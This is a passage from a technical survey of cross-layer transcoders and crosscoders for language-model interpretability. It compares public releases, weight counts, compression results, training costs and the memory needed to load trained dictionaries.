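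| GPT-2 small | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation improved both measures on every model, which suggests that much of the freedom in a standard crosscoder's weights makes its results worse overall. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, SAEs still had the lowest reconstruction error. Hiding layers reduced the probing score by 5 to 9 points, so features that draw on many layers were not the best at recognising these categories. Training fmxcoders took up to 10 per cent longer. Each result comes from a single training run.

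#### Results with fewer weights

An appendix reports tests of crosscoders with fewer weights on Pythia-410M. With an eighth of the weights, error rose from about 3.2 to 4.5 for the CP version and to 8.3 for the tensor-ring version. These figures appear to be in hundredths, because the main results give 0.03 for the full-size version. If so, the CP version with an eighth of the weights had about the same error as the full-size standard crosscoder (0.05). As the CP version shrank, its probing score fell but its functional coherence hardly changed.

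This is the best published evidence that cross-layer weights can be compressed severalfold, but it comes from eight neighbouring layers of one small model. A dictionary spanning more layers might contain more repetition to exploit, or its weights might be harder to compress because of drift over a longer distance. With 1.18 million features on Qwen3-8B, eightfold compression would reduce an acausal crosscoder from 348 billion weights to 43 billion, still about 4.5 times as many as the PLT set.

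The Qwen3-8B CLT would be smaller, at 16 billion weights, if its decoder tolerated the same eightfold compression and its encoder stayed unchanged. The factorisation would carry over to a CLT, but hiding layers during training would not, because each CLT feature reads from only one layer and would have no input when that layer was hidden. Nobody seems to have published a CLT with a factorised decoder.

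## How large are the cross-layer dictionaries trained outside Anthropic?

Because there is no proven way to shrink the decoder, groups outside Anthropic have trained full cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) mostly on models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B seems to be the largest dense model (one that uses all its weights on every token) with a public CLT. Public per-layer transcoders (PLTs) exist for models with up to 27 billion parameters.

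### The public runs

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for making attribution graphs and lists the CLTs the team trained for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. These CLTs are public but not fully independent of Anthropic, because the team did this work in the company's fellowship programme. BluelightAI, an interpretability tools company, has released CLTs for two small Qwen3 models. Earlier sections introduced the groups behind the other rows in the table.

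The weights are calculated from the formula for CLTs. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Group | Model | Layers | Features per layer | CLT weights (billions) | CLT weights ÷ model weights | Tokens | Hardware and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 small | 12 | 24,576 | 1.7 | 14 | 209 million | 8 H100s, 5 h 4 min |
| Goodfire | GPT-2 small | 12 | 49,152 | 3.4 | 27 | – | – |
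| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M | 18 | about 29,000 | 3.5 | 13 | – | – |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B | 26 | about 20,000 | 8.8 | 9 | – | – |
| BluelightAI | Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 20,480 | 9.1 | 15 | – | – |
| BluelightAI | Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 20,480 | 18.2 | 11 | – | – |
| Hanna and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32,768 | 10.2 | 8 | – | – |
| Draye and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 65,536 | 20.4 | 17 | 307 million | 8 H100s, 17 h 35 min |
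| Hanna and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 16,384 | 14.2 | 5 | – | – |
| Hanna and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 98,304 | 85.4 | 33 | – | – |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 36 | 32,768 | 94.2 | 12 | 3.2 billion | 128 GPUs, about 39 h |

Some entries in the table rest on assumptions. BluelightAI's file names include only "20k", interpreted here as 20,480 features per layer because 20,000 in total would give each layer fewer features than the model has dimensions. The Gemma 3 rows list the widest CLTs in the release, on the assumption that the published widths are totals. The time for Qwen3-8B is based on the fastest training step that Zhuo and colleagues measured. For the larger Gemma 2 2B dictionary, Neuronpedia lists 98k features per layer, which matches the total of 2.5 million in the dictionary's name.

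The two largest CLTs, trained on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B, have nearly the same number of weights, although Qwen3-8B has three times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. Because Qwen3-8B is deeper and wider, its CLT has only a third as many features per layer. Anthropic's largest CLT had 30 million features, about 12 times as many as the largest of these.

The package page for *circuit-tracer* also lists a CLT for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. Its name, "clt-131k", could mean 131k features in total or per layer. GPT-OSS 20B has 24 layers and a width of 2,880, so the CLT would have about 5 billion weights if 131k is the total and 122 billion if it is per layer. The larger figure is only about six times the model's own size. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many parallel MLPs, and each token uses a few of them. The extra MLPs don't make the model deeper or wider,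 so they increase its parameter count but not the CLT's.

Poor documentation makes it hard for another group to budget for a run. Training times seem to be public for only three of the CLTs in the table. One GPT-2 dictionary, EleutherAI's *gpt2-mntss-transcoder-clt-relu-sp8*, has no model card.

### CLT-Forge

The most complete public account of a small run comes from CLT-Forge, a library that Draye and colleagues released in March 2026. The library records a model's activations, trains the CLT, describes its features and passes the result to circuit-tracer to make graphs. Draye and colleagues call it the first open-source implementation for training CLTs on a model of about a billion parameters, though Hanna and colleagues had already released a trained CLT for the same Llama model.

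The library can run the model during training or save the model's activity to disk first. To save space, it rounds the numbers to 8 bits and then compresses them with a standard program such as LZ4 or zstd. Zstd makes smaller files than LZ4 but writes more slowly. The library compresses the data in separate chunks, so training can read one chunk without unpacking the rest. Saving activity takes time at the start and is worthwhile only if training reads the same data several times. A group that tries many sparsity settings would benefit most.

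The library divides the features among the GPUs, as Anthropic does. At 12 bytes per weight, the Llama CLT needs about 245 GB, which is too much for a single H100 but comes to only 31 GB on each of eight GPUs. The GPT-2 CLT needs only 27 GB even with every number in 32 bits, so it would have fitted on one GPU, and the other seven only made training faster.

In CLT-Forge's tests with a residual stream of width 2,048, sparse decoding was faster than dense decoding when fewer than about 20 features were active with an expansion factor of 8, or fewer than about 100 with an expansion factor of 32. The larger expansion factor gives each layer 65,536 features, so 100 active features is about one in 650. The Llama run fell below 100 active features within the first third of training. The library uses PyTorch's embedding_bag, which took more than twice as long as the fastest kernels in the August 2025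 comparison, so a faster kernel would probably make it worth switching to sparse decoding earlier.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Total features | 294,912 | 1,048,576 |
| Training tokens per feature | about 710 | about 290 |
| Number format | 32-bit | 16-bit |
| GPU hours | 41 | 141 |
| Final L0, apparently per layer | 10.0 | 22.5 |
| Explained variance | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At $3 per GPU hour, the runs would cost about $120 and $420, which a university group can afford. The Qwen3-8B run would cost nearly $15,000 at that rate, even with its fastest code. These figures exclude failed and exploratory runs.

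Draye and colleagues say a Llama CLT has 27.4 billion weights, but that figure is for an expansion factor of 48 and excludes the decoders that write to a feature's own layer. The run they report used an expansion factor of 32, which gives 20.4 billion weights with all decoders included.

Dense training of the Llama CLT would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, or 20 GPU hours on H100s at half their peak speed. The real run took seven times as long, even though it used sparse decoding for much of training. The dense version of the Qwen3-8B run also came out at about seven times its arithmetic estimate. Two runs are too few for a reliable rule, but a group planning its first CLT would be wise to allow for a gap of this size. For GPT-2 the gap was about 36-fold, partly because 32-bit arithmetic is slower and small matrices use less of a large GPU's capacity.

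Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95, which they say are similar to those of earlier CLTs. These scores suggest that the software works, but they don't show that the CLTs were worth training, because the researchers didn't train PLTs with the same compute for comparison. In the GPT-2 run, explained variance peaked early and then fell as the sparsity penalty rose, while the number of dead features grew.

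### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December. It includes sparse autoencoders and PLTs for every layer of the 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B Gemma 3 models. It also includes weakly causal crosscoders, each covering four layers, for all five models, but CLTs for only the 270M and 1B models.

McDougall and colleagues don't explain why the CLTs stop at 1 billion parameters, but the likely reason is the resources needed to train them. With their sparse kernels, the amount of arithmetic grows roughly linearly with depth instead of quadratically, but they still describe multi-layer dictionaries as much more resource-intensive to train than single-layer ones.

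For each of the two models, the release includes eight CLTs, covering every combination of two widths, two sparsity targets, and the presence or absence of skip connections. Each also has a version fine-tuned for the chat model. The variants are useful for studying how these choices affect a CLT, but they don't show whether the same team could have trained one CLT for a larger model with the same resources.

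The published widths are 256k and 512k. McDougall and colleagues don't say whether these are totals or counts per layer, but they are probably totals. If they were counts per layer, the larger CLT for Gemma 3 1B would have about 228 billion weights, more than twice as many as the CLT for Qwen3-8B.

The crosscoders can be trained on larger models because they cover only four layers. The widest one for the 27B model has about a million features. If that figure is also a total, the crosscoder has about 20 billion weights, fewer than the model. A version covering all 62 layers would have 183 billion. Because the four layers are spread through the model, a crosscoder can show that a feature persists across distant layers, but not what happens between them.

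McDougall and colleagues also compared attribution graphs on one prompt for the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. The CLTs needed fewer features than the PLTs to account for a given share of the influence. Skip connections helped both kinds, whereas in the earlier GPT-2 experiments they usually lowered the replacement score. However, one prompt is weak evidence, and the two studies used different measures.

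### When a full CLT is too expensive

Most groups that study larger models use PLTs. Hanna and Ameisen studied planning using PLTs with 163,840 features per layer on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and described their study as the largest of feature circuits on open models at the time. For the 14B model, which has 40 layers and a width of 5,120, the PLT set has 67 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model itself. A CLT with the same features would have 721 billion. Training it would take about 8.7 TB of memory for the weights, gradients and optimiser states, which would require at least 109 H100s before counting activations. Researchers could train a smaller CLT, but it would have far fewer features than the PLTs they already had.

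Other groups cover fewer layers. The two-layer CLT in *Chessformer* has 8,192 features per layer and 42 million weights. A CLT for all eight layers would have 369 million, less than a quarter as many as the GPT-2 CLT that took 41 GPU hours. Memory can't have been the obstacle, and *Chessformer* cites limited compute as one reason for covering only two layers. A group whose main project is something else may therefore train a much smaller CLT than a modern GPU could handle.

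A third option is to use the model's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* built attribution graphs from the strongest neurons in each layer. At practical levels of sparsity, these graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs built with Google DeepMind's PLTs. They still helped identify neurons related to distress and apology in the 27B chat version of Gemma 3, for which no CLT appears to exist. That result doesn't show what a CLT would have added.

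### Loading and using a finished CLT

Using a trained CLT takes much less memory than training one, because it needs no gradients or optimiser states. At 16 bits per weight, the files take up a sixth of the memory that the usual training set-up needs. They are still large, as these calculated sizes show.

| CLT | Whole CLT (GB) | Encoders only (GB) | PLT set with the same features (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
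| Llama 3.2 1B, 32,768 features per layer | 20 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 features per layer | 28 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 65,536 features per layer | 41 | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 98,304 features per layer | 171 | 11.8 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 32,768 features per layer | 188 | 9.7 | 19.3 |

Loading the larger Gemma CLT in full would take three 80 GB GPUs, although the Gemma model itself fits on a gaming card. The circuit-tracer library avoids this by leaving the decoders on disk and loading them onto the GPU only when needed. The encoders still have to process every token, but a graph needs decoder columns only for the active features. A 20-token prompt with 200 active features per token needs 4,000 sets of columns, or about 250 MB of the 159 GB decoder.

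Hanna and colleagues say this keeps memory use close to that of the model alone. The calculated sizes support that for the smaller Gemma CLT, whose encoders take 2 GB compared with the model's 5 GB. But the larger CLT's encoders take more than twice as much memory as the model. The package page for *circuit-tracer* also lists an option to load encoders only when needed, which would reduce memory use further but require more reading from disk. Both options require files in the library's own format, so users may first have to convert a CLT from another source.

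Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. The free GPUs on Google Colab are sufficient for Gemma 2 2B. Disk space can be a bigger problem. Hanna and Ameisen advise having 3 TB available to repeat their study of five models, which uses only PLTs. People without a suitable computer can make graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B on Neuronpedia, which stores the dictionaries and runs the models.

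Long prompts need more memory with any kind of dictionary. With 200 active features per token, a 1,000-token prompt has 200,000 active features, and a table of every connection between them would take 160 GB at 32 bits per entry. By default, circuit-tracer keeps at most 7,500 features, which cuts the table to about 225 MB. A CLT needs additional memory because each active feature has several decoder columns. For the larger Gemma CLT, the columns for all 200,000 features would take about 12 GB, compared with 0.9 GB for PLTs with the same number of active features.
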